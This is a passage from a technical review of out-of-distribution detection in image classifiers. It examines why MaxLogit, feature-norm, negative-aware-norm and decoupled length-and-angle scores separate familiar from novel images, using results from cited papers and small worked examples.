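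A more serious limit is that each feature's type is defined on images of the predicted class. Dogs don't activate a feature for wheels, so blurring a dog hardly affects it, and the feature counts as neutral for "dog". If a new object has wheels and the wheel feature has a negative weight for "dog", the wheels lower the dog logit, but none of the four totals includes this effect. The test therefore shows that missing familiar features lower the logit substantially, but it can't rule out that unexpected features lower it too. Comparing the four totals with the whole drop in each logit would show how much they leave out.

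The PASCAL network was also a poor detector, with a max-logit AUROC of 67%. The breakdown may differ in networks where the score works well.

Other evidence for the mechanism doesn't depend on classifying features. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) followed the signal through the layers of small networks while rotating handwritten digits and adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which passes some directions on much more strongly than others. The more they altered the images, the less the features lined up with the strong directions, so the signal weakened in the later layers and the fixed biases increasingly determined the output. This fits the idea that the signal from unfamiliar input weakens because it lines up poorly with those directions. But the altered images belonged to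 familiar classes, so the result is only indirect evidence about new ones.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. One was that MaxLogit would detect new classes better than the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a feature vector is from the nearest class average:

$$\min_k\, (h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around these averages, pooled over all classes. The distance gives a feature the same weight for every class, whereas a logit depends mostly on the features that matter for its own class. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

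| Dataset | Known / new classes | MaxLogit | MSP | DICE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 88.3 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 54.0 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 81.4 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet-1K, easy | 1,000 / 1,000 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, hard | 1,000 / 1,000 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 73.3 | 51.5 |

DICE sets 90% of the last layer's weights to zero, including all the negative ones, and then computes the logsumexp. It stays within about four points of MaxLogit in every comparison, so the positive contributions alone contain most of the evidence.

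The prediction about the Mahalanobis distance has not held up on newer networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the scores on 44 ImageNet models, using five collections of unfamiliar images. The average FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar images accepted) was 49.0% for MaxLogit and 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance, which did better on 36 of the 44 models. Dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the distance lowered the distance's average to 34.9%, and it then did better than MaxLogit on every model.

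MaxLogit compares more favorably when the new classes resemble the known ones. On SSB-hard, a collection of such classes, it beat the plain Mahalanobis distance on all three networks that Müller and Hein examine in detail, although the Mahalanobis distance with normalized features beat MaxLogit on two of them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) also concludes from a large benchmark that magnitude-sensitive scores such as MaxLogit are generally more reliable than others. The early Mahalanobis results therefore reflect how people computed the distance more than whether familiarity is the best signal. The hypothesis still stands because it explains how MaxLogit works and doesn't require every other score to be worse.

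Another prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make it look new. On PASCAL, blurring only the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, a large drop for a detector that started only 17 points above guessing. The blurred objects still scored slightly higher than the sharp new ones on average, perhaps because their outlines and backgrounds remained familiar.

The remaining prediction was that training on extra classes would help, because the network would learn more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer trained one DenseNet on 10 classes of CIFAR-100 and another on the same 10 plus 80 more. For both networks, they computed the score from only the 10 original logits and tested how well it detected the remaining 10 classes. Training on the extra classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

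It also made the features more specialized. They counted a feature as active on an image if its activation was in the top 40% of all activations. In the first network, most features were active on 30–50% of the known images, and none on fewer than 20%. In the second, many were active much less often, including five on at most 2%. However, the second network was also trained on nine times as many images. Vaze and colleagues found that a better classifier usually gives a better max-logit score, so the improvement doesn't specifically support the Familiarity Hypothesis.

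Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues come closer to a controlled test in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, where they trained networks on the same bird photographs with labels of varying detail. Networks trained on species labels were better at detecting new birds than those trained on broader groups, even when the new birds came from quite different groups. More detailed labels can therefore help without more images, though they also made the networks better at classifying known birds.

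Müller and Hein's results suggest the same for newer networks. Ten of their models come both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. MaxLogit's FPR95 averages 39.8% with the pretraining and 60.8% without it, and nine of the ten models improve. Some of this gain may be spurious, because SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K and the pretrained networks may have been trained on its supposedly new classes.

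### Unexpected features that the logit ignores

The success of the Mahalanobis distance on newer networks suggests that the feature vector contains evidence of novelty that the logit lacks. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose the *attenuation hypothesis* to explain this. To tell its classes apart, a network learns weights near zero for features that don't matter to a given class. A new object may activate those features in unusual ways, but the small weights mean that this barely changes the logit.

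To illustrate the problem, they compared images of one ImageNet class with the NINCO images that Hiera-H, a large vision transformer, most confidently assigned to that class. NINCO is designed to contain no ImageNet classes. The average logits were similar, at 8.959 for the ImageNet images and 8.143 for the NINCO images, even though the feature vectors looked clearly different.

The COSTARR score joins the raw features and their contributions to the predicted class into one vector. It uses the angle between this vector and the class's average vector to measure their similarity, then multiplies that similarity by the rescaled maximum logit. For the same class, the average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369. With Hiera-H on all of NINCO, the AUROC was 90.7% for COSTARR, 83.5% for MSP and 78.6% for MaxLogit.

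Small weights may not be the main problem, however. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested versions of the score that compare only the raw features or only the contributions with the class averages. They measured the share of known images that the system accepts and names correctly, averaged over all rates of accepting new images. On Hiera-H and NINCO, the result was 70.6% for MaxLogit, 80.7% with contributions alone, 80.9% with raw features alone and 81.2% for the full score. The contributions do almost as well as the raw features, even though they have already been multiplied by the small weights.

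The larger loss on this network seems to come from summing the contributions. A few very strong contributions can produce a high logit even when the overall pattern looks nothing like the predicted class. Comparing the whole pattern detects this mismatch. On ResNet-50, by contrast, the contributions alone reach only 36.5%, against 68.1% for the raw features. However, these versions also pick the class by similarity, so part of the gap may come from misclassifying known images.

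MaxLogit does poorly on these networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five networks on four collections, and MSP had a higher AUROC than MaxLogit in 19 of the 20 combinations. The direct evidence for the Familiarity Hypothesis comes from older convolutional networks, and repeating the blurring experiment on transformers would help test how far the hypothesis extends.

### The multi-view account

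*Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2025) explains the score with a mathematical model of images. In this *multi-view* model, each class has several main features, such as a car's wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of them is enough to recognize the class. An image can also contain weak versions of another class's features, such as headlights that resemble a cat's eyes. The explanation depends on the assumption that unfamiliar images contain only these weak features and noise.

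Suppose each class has two main features. In the model, a main feature has a strength of at least 1 and a weak one at most 0.4. An unfamiliar image can therefore reach at most 0.8 for any class, while a familiar image reaches at least 1 if it shows one main feature and at least 2 if it shows both. A network that responded equally to every feature would give every familiar image a higher maximum logit than any unfamiliar one.

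A single network tends to learn only one main feature per class and to memorize the training images that lack it. It then gives low logits to new photographs of a familiar class that show only the other feature. If 80% of familiar images show both features and the rest show one at random, a threshold that rejects every unfamiliar image also rejects about 10% of the familiar ones. *Ensemble distillation*, which trains a network to imitate the averaged outputs of several others, should teach the network both features and reduce this error almost to zero.

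In practice, distillation lowered MaxLogit's FPR95 only from 41.7% to 38.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.2% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100. The proofs assume a network that responds equally to every feature it has learned, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Lei and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts the logits by training on additional unfamiliar images. With that method, distillation lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 43.0% to 36.6%. With an older method that also trains on unfamiliar images, distillation didn't improve the FPR95 (46.2% against 46.9%).

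The two accounts are less opposed than they first appear, because both treat the maximum logit as a measure of how much familiar material an image contains. The multi-view account adds that a fully visible familiar object can get a low logit if the network never learned the features it shows. But its claim that unfamiliar images score lower follows almost directly from the assumption that their familiar features are weak, which is wrong for a new species that looks much like a known one. The Familiarity Hypothesis has better direct support, because its main evidence comes from measuring features in a trained network.

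### Failures to expect in use

Familiar objects that are partly hidden or altered can cause false alarms. A dog behind a fence loses some of the features that support the "dog" logit, so the system may reject the photograph even when it labels the dog correctly. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that noise and unusual styles can have a similar effect. To test for this, one can cover part of the object in familiar test photographs and count how many more the system rejects. If many of the rejected images still have the right label, a second photograph from another angle may be more useful than a lower threshold.

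A new object beside a familiar one goes undetected, as it does with multi-label classifiers. One remedy is to score individual pixels. Another, which Dietterich and Guyer recommend, is to find the objects first and score each one separately. They also suggest training a general detector of interesting image content, which could flag a region that looks like an object but activates few learned features.

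*New classes that share features with known ones* are also accepted as known, usually with the label of a close relative. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap". They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on 745 bird species and, separately, 1,501 insect species, so that the networks would not have seen the new classes in pretraining. They then measured how detection varies with a new species' taxonomic distance from the known ones. For new species from a familiar genus, MaxLogit's AUROC was only 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects.

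Detection generally improved with distance, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than animals from other groups. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because plants often appeared in the backgrounds of the bird and insect photographs used to train the networks. A system trained on photographs with typical backgrounds might therefore accept an image of the background alone, which is easy to test.

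*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) likewise reports that a network trained on handwritten digits detects noise more easily than characters from other alphabets. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since noise would be easier to detect with almost any sensible score.

Close relatives are hard to detect with other scores too. With ensembles of five networks, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 70.1% for the closest new birds, against 64.1% for the distance to the nearest training image in feature space. Lang and colleagues tried to discourage features shared by whole groups of species, which raised the single-network AUROC from 68.0% to 69.9% for birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% for insects. Encouraging such features instead gave 69.3% and 76.6%, so there is little reason to prefer either approach based on AUROC. Discouraging shared features also made distant classes harder to detect.

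Deliberate manipulation can make a new object look familiar. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) confirmed on one small network that slight changes to an image can easily raise its maximum logit. The score can screen out unfamiliar inputs that arrive by accident, but it offers little protection against someone trying to get an image accepted.

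## Using the length of the feature vector as a score

Dietterich and Guyer found that images from new classes activate fewer of the features a network has learned. The feature vectors of these images should therefore be shorter, and length alone might serve as a rejection score. Such a score would need no class weights, so it would also work for networks without a classification layer. Park and colleagues trace the idea to Akshay Dhamija, Manuel Günther and Terrance Boult, who noticed in 2018 that familiar inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones.

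Length here means the *feature norm*, not the number of entries. The ordinary (L2) norm is the square root of the sum of squares, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. Many networks end with ReLU, a function that replaces negative activations with zero, so their L1 norm is the sum of the activations.

### Why familiar inputs have longer vectors

Familiar images may have longer feature vectors because cross-entropy training tends to lengthen their logit vectors, and lengthening the feature vectors is one way to do that. Training applies no such pressure to the feature vectors of unfamiliar images. Vaze and colleagues make a similar argument.

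Park and colleagues object that weight decay can make feature vectors shorter overall as training goes on, yet those of familiar inputs stay clearly longer than those of unfamiliar ones. The gap therefore can't depend on familiar vectors growing in absolute terms. The explanation can still hold in relative terms, because weight decay may shorten all vectors while the loss counteracts this only for familiar inputs.

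Their own explanation involves a second classifier hidden in the same network. Take the last layer's weights and keep only their signs, so that $b_{k,i}$ is $+1$ if feature $i$ has a positive weight for class $k$ and $-1$ otherwise. The hidden logit of class $k$ is then $\sum_i b_{k,i}h_i$. The same construction works at earlier layers, except that the weights connecting those layers to the logits change from input to input. Park and colleagues prove that

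$$0 \le \lVert h \rVert_1 - \sum_i b_{k,i}h_i \le \lVert h \rVert_\infty\, \lVert \operatorname{sign}(h) - b_k \rVert_1.$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert_\infty$ is the largest activation, and $\operatorname{sign}(h)$ is $+1$ for active features and $-1$ for inactive ones. After ReLU, the difference in the middle is twice the total activation of the features that count against class $k$. If no active feature counts against the correct class, the L1 norm equals the largest hidden logit.

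In this made-up example, the first two of four features count for "dog" and against "cat", and the other two do the reverse.

| Image | Features | Hidden logit, dog | Hidden logit, cat | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar | (1, 1, 3, 2) | −3 | 3 | 7 |

The familiar image meets the condition, and its norm equals its largest hidden logit. The unfamiliar image activates features of both classes, so its largest hidden logit is lower than the familiar image's but its norm is higher. To rule out such cases, the proof assumes that the hidden logits of unfamiliar inputs stay below those of every familiar input even after adding the error bound. The theorem links the norm to a maximum logit, but relies on other work to explain why unfamiliar inputs should have low logits.

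In a small five-layer network, the hidden classifiers became more accurate during training, and the gap between the norm and the hidden logit shrank. In practice, the gap doesn't vanish. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest hidden logit has an AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR95 of 36.9%, compared with 92.4% and 43.0% for the L1 norm. If the two scores were equal on every image, their results would be identical. (All FPR95 figures in this section are shares of unfamiliar images accepted.)

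### Training with random labels

The theorem does not require the labels to be object classes. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of label and using the L1 norm to detect images from six other collections.

| Labels | Separates unfamiliar images from training images | Also works for new familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes | Yes | Yes |
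| One label per image, with altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| One label per image, no copies | Yes | No |
| Two labels assigned at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | No |

A network trained to tell images apart produces longer feature vectors for its training images than for other images, even if the labels are meaningless. If every image has the same label, the network has nothing to tell apart, and nearly all images activate the same features. The gap in length extends to new photographs only if images that share a label have something in common. Park and colleagues call the norm "class-agnostic", which is right in that the network needs no human labels, though it still needs a sensible rule for grouping images.

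The result with random labels also shows that the feature norm may separate unfamiliar images perfectly from the training set because the network memorized the training images. Any test of the score therefore has to use familiar images that the network didn't train on.

### The negative-aware norm

A familiar image should switch off the features that count against its class. After ReLU, a switched-off feature has an activation of zero however strongly the network suppressed it, so the L1 norm gives no credit for this. Park and colleagues therefore divide the norm by the number of active features, $\lVert h \rVert_0$:

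$$\text{NAN}(h) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert_1}{\lVert h \rVert_0}.$$

They call this the *negative-aware norm* (NAN), though it is just the average activation of the active features. In the example above, it is 5/2 = 2.5 for the familiar image and 7/4 = 1.75 for the unfamiliar one, which corrects the ranking. The method assumes that familiar images have fewer active features. This is compatible with Dietterich and Guyer's higher counts for familiar images, because they counted only features above a threshold, and a familiar image can have more strong activations and fewer weak ones.

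The benefit depends heavily on which layer supplies the features. The *pooled features* are the usual input to a ResNet's last layer. A *projection head* is a small network added on top of them, common in methods that train by comparing pairs of images. The figures are percentages.

| Network and layer | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, NAN | FPR95, L1 norm | FPR95, NAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pooled features | 93.3 | 93.6 | 40.4 | 38.9 |
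| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, projection head | 92.4 | 94.9 | 43.0 | 30.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, pooled features | 87.1 | 86.3 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, projection head | 58.0 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 31.6 |

The last row gives the main result, an AUROC of 92.3% on ImageNet, which falls to 58.0% without the division. Plain length is this weak on ImageNet only inside the projection head. On ordinary pooled features it reaches 87.1%, and the division lowers the AUROC slightly. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) lists 86.2% for logsumexp and 82.0% for MSP on a standard ResNet-50 with the same four collections. If the weights are comparable, plain length on pooled features is about as good as logsumexp.

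Length also contributes very little to NAN's 92.3%. Ranking images only by how few features are active gives an average of 91.5% on the same four collections, so NAN's score in that layer depends mostly on the number of active features.

On CIFAR-10, plain length scores 92% or 93% in either layer. With the projection head, it beats both MSP and MaxLogit. But this network divides its final vector by its length before computing the logits, so the maximum logit does not directly depend on the length. This puts MaxLogit at a disadvantage that it would not have in an ordinary classifier.

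NAN is more useful when there are no labels. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels, it has an AUROC of 87.6%, compared with 84.1% for the distance to the nearest training features. Dividing a distance score by NAN combines the two and raises the 92.3% in the table to between 93.0% and 93.4%. NAN is weaker on harder images. Adding three more collections lowers its average to 87.4%, with only 69.7% on ImageNet-O, a collection of new classes.

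Some architectures remove the length by design. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 ends in *layer normalization*, which brings every feature vector to the same length and then multiplies each feature by a learned constant. Park and colleagues had to add and train a projection head to use their score, NAN. It then reached 85.6%, compared with 83.3% for MSP and 63.8% for the L1 norm.

### From feature length to logit length

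Longer feature vectors usually give longer logit vectors. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, express this as a pair of bounds. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the class weight vectors, so that $z = Wh + b$. Its *singular values* are the factors by which it stretches certain perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest of them. Then

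$$\sigma_{\min}\lVert h \rVert - \lVert b \rVert \le \lVert z \rVert \le \sigma_{\max}\lVert h \rVert + \lVert b \rVert.$$

The biases matter little, since their length was only about 2–4% of $\sigma_{\max}$ in the networks measured. Feature norm and logit norm were roughly proportional on four image collections.

The upper bound always holds, but the lower bound fails when there are more features than classes. The final weight matrix of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 maps 512 features to 10 logits, so at least 502 perpendicular directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. If the class weights sum to zero, as weight decay encourages, there are at least 503. Moving the feature vector along these directions can lengthen it without changing any logit.

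To repair the bound, split the feature vector into a part $h_{\text{in}}$ within the span of the class weights and a perpendicular part $h_{\text{out}}$. The squared lengths add up:

$$\lVert h \rVert^2 = \lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h_{\text{out}} \rVert^2.$$

The lower bound holds if we replace $\lVert h \rVert$ with $\lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert$ and take $\sigma_{\min}$ to be the smallest nonzero singular value. Suppose a familiar image's feature vector has a component of length 4 inside the span and none outside it, while an unfamiliar image's has components of length 3 inside and 4 outside. The total lengths are 4 and 5, so the feature norm ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar. The logit norm ranks the two correctly if the matrix stretches all directions in the span equally and the biases are negligible.

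The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee that the proportionality Ding and colleagues observed will hold for other trained networks and images. One reason to expect exceptions is that the residual used in SIRC, the part outside the main feature directions, tends to be longer for unfamiliar images. In a test on ImageNet by Park and colleagues, the residual had an average AUROC of 88.3% over seven collections, compared with 60.4% for the L1 norm. The main feature directions need not match the span of the class weights, but the result suggests how the full norm can fail. A shorter part inside the span and a longer part outside it are both evidence of an unfamiliar image, and the full norm loses some of that evidence by adding the two parts together.

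A long feature vector within the span of the class weights can still have a low maximum logit, because the logit also depends on how closely the vector points towards one class's weights. The MaxNorm and MaxCosine scores measure length and direction separately.

### Evidence from larger networks

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* favors magnitude-sensitive scores. It includes separate ResNet-50 tests for new classes and for altered images of familiar classes, so we can see where the advantage of these scores comes from. The table gives the AUROC in percent, with easy and hard versions of a test averaged.

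| Test images | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes with noise, blur and similar damage | 64.6 | 67.9 |
| Familiar classes in artistic renditions | 80.5 | 86.7 |
| Familiar birds on new backgrounds | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| New ImageNet classes | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| New bird species | 83.8 | 83.8 |

MaxLogit's whole gain over MSP comes from damaged photographs and artistic renditions. On new classes, the two are practically tied. That is a serious limit for a system meant to reject new classes, and such a system may be right to accept a sketch of a dog. MaxLogit's advantage also disappears on a measure that rewards accepting altered images the network names correctly and rejecting those it gets wrong. Averaged over thresholds, this measure was 0.661 for MSP and 0.658 for MaxLogit.

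On CIFAR-10, MaxLogit is about one point ahead of MSP over six collections of unfamiliar images (94.4% against 93.4%). Training with mixup lowers MaxLogit to 86.6% and MSP to 87.8%. Two-dimensional plots of the features show longer vectors for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, for both CIFAR-10 and birds. But the comparisons with MSP use a logit score, so they support using length as a score only indirectly.

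Müller and Hein say that the pattern described by Park and colleagues "does not hold generally" and that it appeared mostly in simple networks trained for a very long time. In some of the pretrained ImageNet models they examined, unfamiliar images have longer feature vectors than familiar ones.

Their main example, the transformer SwinV2-B, is less clear-cut. Many unfamiliar images do have short vectors in this network, as Park and colleagues would expect, but the typical length also differs strongly between familiar classes. A single threshold on length would therefore reject many familiar images from the classes with short vectors, much as a single max-logit threshold did in street scenes.

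Short vectors cause the opposite problem for the Mahalanobis distance on this network, because they are close to the class averages and so look familiar. Detection worsened when Müller and Hein artificially shortened the features of unfamiliar images, and improved when they lengthened them. Normalizing the features before computing the distance improved detection on 41 of 44 models. Length could still be useful as a separate score, because plain black or single-color images often produce short vectors, which the Mahalanobis distance tends to miss and a threshold on the norm might catch.

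Results on the 44 models also depend heavily on the training recipe. Logsumexp, which normally rises with feature length, has a worse FPR95 than MSP on 18 of them. On a recent ResNet-50, it accepts 95.9% of unfamiliar images, compared with 72.0% for MSP. On another ResNet-50, trained by comparing pairs of images from labeled classes, it accepts 47.3%, compared with 54.0% for MSP. NAN appears to have achieved its 92.3%, the best ImageNet result for a norm, on this second network, which already suited scores of this type.

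### Choosing an earlier layer

The last layer isn't always the best place to measure length. Yu and colleagues found that unfamiliar images can strongly activate the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 while only weakly activating the block before it. The activation plots in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* fit this, since house numbers from SVHN look very different from CIFAR-10 images in the early layers and more similar in the later ones. New classes from CIFAR-10 itself differ from the training classes only in the later layers.

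A convolutional block outputs a grid of activations, or channel, for each feature. Yu and colleagues set the negative values to zero, take the square root of the sum of squares in each channel, and average the results over the channels to get the block's norm. To choose a block without using unfamiliar images, they cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces, which destroys the object but keeps its textures. They divide the norm for the original image by the norm for the shuffled version, average this ratio over the training images, and pick the block with the highest average.

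| Training data | Network | Chosen block | AUROC, norm | AUROC, logsumexp | FPR95, norm | FPR95, logsumexp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Second to last | 94.4 | 94.1 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | Second to last | 97.3 | 92.0 | 13.5 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | Third to last | 91.2 | 91.7 | 39.3 | 46.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Second to last | 91.6 | 86.2 | 35.5 | 58.4 |
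| ImageNet | VGG-16 | Last | 94.1 | 88.1 | 27.6 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | Last | 90.3 | 87.5 | 35.6 | 61.6 |

The feature norm accepts fewer unfamiliar images than logsumexp on all six networks. On ResNet-50, however, capping unusually large activations before computing the logsumexp does better than the norm, with an FPR95 of 31.4%.

The averages also don't show that the norm is better at rejecting visually simple images than detailed ones. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it wrongly accepts only 7.1% of house numbers, compared with 30.5% for logsumexp, but 62.5% of Places365 scenes, compared with 43.7%. Detailed images strongly activate the edge detectors in early layers, whatever they depict. A network with few later blocks may not reduce that activation enough, so the score partly measures how detailed an image is.

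Yu and colleagues also kept the logits and replaced only their length, using the chosen block's norm instead of the last block's when computing existing scores. On the ResNet-18, this lowered the FPR95 of logsumexp from 29.7% to 17.6%, which is also better than the norm alone. On the WideResNet, it lowered the FPR95 only to 24.0%, and the norm alone was much better.

### Checking the norm before using it

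The jigsaw images make an easy first check, but the average ratio can mislead. If shuffling halves the norm of one image and doubles that of another, the ratios of original to shuffled norm are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, even though the two changes are equal and opposite. The ratio also compares each image only with its own shuffled copy, whereas a single threshold has to work for all images.

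A safer approach is to take a few hundred familiar images that the network didn't train on, compute the feature norms of the originals and their shuffled copies at each candidate layer, and calculate the AUROC for separating the two groups. An AUROC near 50% is a good reason to drop that layer. Even a layer with a high AUROC needs further testing, because shuffled photographs are a poor stand-in for a new species or a new kind of vehicle.

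If the typical norm differs between predicted classes on the same familiar images, standardizing it by class may help, as it did for max-logit scores in street scenes.

The decisive test compares the norm with MaxLogit on the kind of unfamiliar images the system will receive, including cluttered pictures and close relatives of the known classes. If the norm does worse, a singular value decomposition of the last layer's weights can separate $h_{\text{in}}$ from $h_{\text{out}}$, and their lengths can be tested as two scores. If unfamiliar images have a shorter $h_{\text{in}}$ and a longer $h_{\text{out}}$, the full norm loses evidence by combining them, and a short $h_{\text{in}}$ or a long $h_{\text{out}}$ is the better warning sign.

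## Weighing length and direction separately

Writing a logit's dot product in terms of lengths and angles separates the effects of length and direction. If $\theta_k$ is the angle between the feature vector $h$ and the weight vector $w_k$, then

$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k + b_k.$$

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, drop the bias and treat all the weight vectors as equally long. They justify this by *neural collapse*, a pattern that networks approach late in training. The features of each class gather around one point, and the weight vectors line up with these points and become equal in length. The largest logit is then a constant times the product of two scores:

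$$\text{MaxNorm} = \lVert h \rVert, \qquad \text{MaxCosine} = \max_k \cos\theta_k.$$

Real networks don't collapse completely, so the weight lengths can still matter a little. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) scored images by the cosine between the predicted class's weights and the image's features, with the average feature vector subtracted from the features. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, multiplying this cosine by the length of the weight vector raised the average AUROC from 83.3% to 84.4%.

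Multiplying length by cosine gives equal weight to equal percentage changes in each. A 10% drop in length lowers the maximum logit as much as a 10% drop in the cosine, even on a network where length is a poor indicator of whether an input is familiar. The factor that varies more in percentage terms therefore has more effect on the ranking, even if it is less informative.

Zhang and Xiang measured length and direction separately on a WideResNet-40-2, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. The average AUROC over six collections of unfamiliar images was 76.21% for MSP, 80.96% for MaxLogit, 81.78% for MaxCosine and 56.93% for MaxNorm. They concluded that length was limiting MaxLogit's performance.

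### Replacing the product with a weighted sum

Their remedy, *Decoupling MaxLogit* (DML), adds the two scores and gives the cosine an adjustable weight:

$$\text{DML} = \lambda\,\text{MaxCosine} + \text{MaxNorm}.$$

A cosine is never above 1, while a length might be 10 or 20, so the method first divides each score by its sum over the familiar data. Both sums cover the same images, so dividing by the averages instead would give the same ranking.

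When inputs have lengths and cosines close to average, DML with $\lambda = 1$ ranks them much as MaxLogit does, because small percentage changes in a product's factors roughly add up to the percentage change in the product. A larger $\lambda$ gives direction more influence, and $\lambda = 0$ leaves only length. In this made-up example, familiar images have an average cosine of 0.5 and an average length of 10, and every weight vector has length 1.

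| Image | Cosine | Length | MaxLogit | DML, $\lambda=0$ | DML, $\lambda=1$ | DML, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, cluttered | 0.40 | 12 | 4.8 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Familiar, small object | 0.60 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 1.95 | 3.15 |

MaxLogit ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar because that image's vector is long. The ranking reverses at $\lambda = 1.125$, and any larger weight ranks the two images correctly.

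On the CIFAR-100 network, DML reached an average AUROC of 82.34%, which is 1.4 points better than MaxLogit but only 0.6 better than MaxCosine, which needs no tuning. DML's FPR95 (here the share of unfamiliar images accepted) was slightly worse than MaxLogit's, at 73.98% against 73.09%. DML had a better AUROC than MaxLogit on five of the six collections, but on LSUN-Crop, which contains cropped photographs of scenes, its AUROC was much lower, at 87.57% against 92.86%.

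Zhang and Xiang choose $\lambda$ by testing how well the score separates familiar images from Gaussian noise. This avoids using real unfamiliar images, but noise may be too easy to detect for the test to be informative. Hendrycks and colleagues found that MSP and MaxLogit both separated Gaussian noise from ImageNet photographs perfectly. If many values of $\lambda$ do equally well on noise, the test gives no basis for choosing between them. Even if one value clearly does best on noise, it may be wrong for photographs, as the result on LSUN-Crop suggests.

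### Training for a better length or a better angle

A *cosine classifier* removes length from the training loss. Its logits are $s\cos\theta_k$, with a fixed scale $s$ that Zhang and Xiang set to 40. Without scaling, softmax over 100 classes could not give any class a probability above 7%, because cosines only range from −1 to 1. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) brought this kind of classifier to OOD detection from work on face recognition and similar tasks.

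On CIFAR-100, switching to a cosine classifier raised MaxNorm from 56.93% to 76.39%, and MaxCosine from 81.78% to 84.14%. Zhang and Xiang explain that an ordinary classifier can lower its loss by lengthening the feature vectors of easy images rather than improving on hard ones. The vectors of familiar images then vary widely in length, and the short ones from hard images are difficult to tell from those of unfamiliar images. Lengthening a vector doesn't lower a cosine classifier's loss, so training has to improve the angles.

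In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, Noh, Jeong and Lee offer a probabilistic argument for why unfamiliar images should have shorter feature vectors even though length has no effect on the loss. They treat a logit as proportional to the probability of a class given that the input is familiar. That probability is a fraction with the probability of familiarity as its denominator. The cosine is also a fraction, with the feature length in its denominator, so they match feature length to the probability of familiarity. But proportional fractions need not have proportional denominators, so this match is a conjecture.

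Another possible reason is geometric. Because changing the length of $h$ doesn't change the loss, the gradient with respect to $h$ is perpendicular to $h$, and a step perpendicular to a vector makes it longer. For instance, moving the vector (3, 0) sideways by 1 gives (3, 1), which increases its length from 3 to about 3.16. Training may therefore gradually lengthen the features of the training images and of others like them. But training adjusts the network's weights, not the features directly, so this is at most a tendency.

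Noh and colleagues' experiments support the conjecture better than their derivation does. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, the feature lengths of CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers overlapped heavily, but with cosine training they overlapped very little. When the researchers blended the two kinds of image, the feature vectors tended to get shorter as the house number's share increased.

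Zhang and Xiang also tried two other losses. *Center loss* penalizes the squared distance between each feature vector and its class average, which encourages feature vectors of the same class to have similar lengths. *Focal loss* multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\gamma = 2$, this multiplies the loss by 0.01 for an easy image with $p = 0.9$ but by 0.25 for a harder one with $p = 0.5$. Training therefore concentrates on hard images, whose features may point away from their class's weights.

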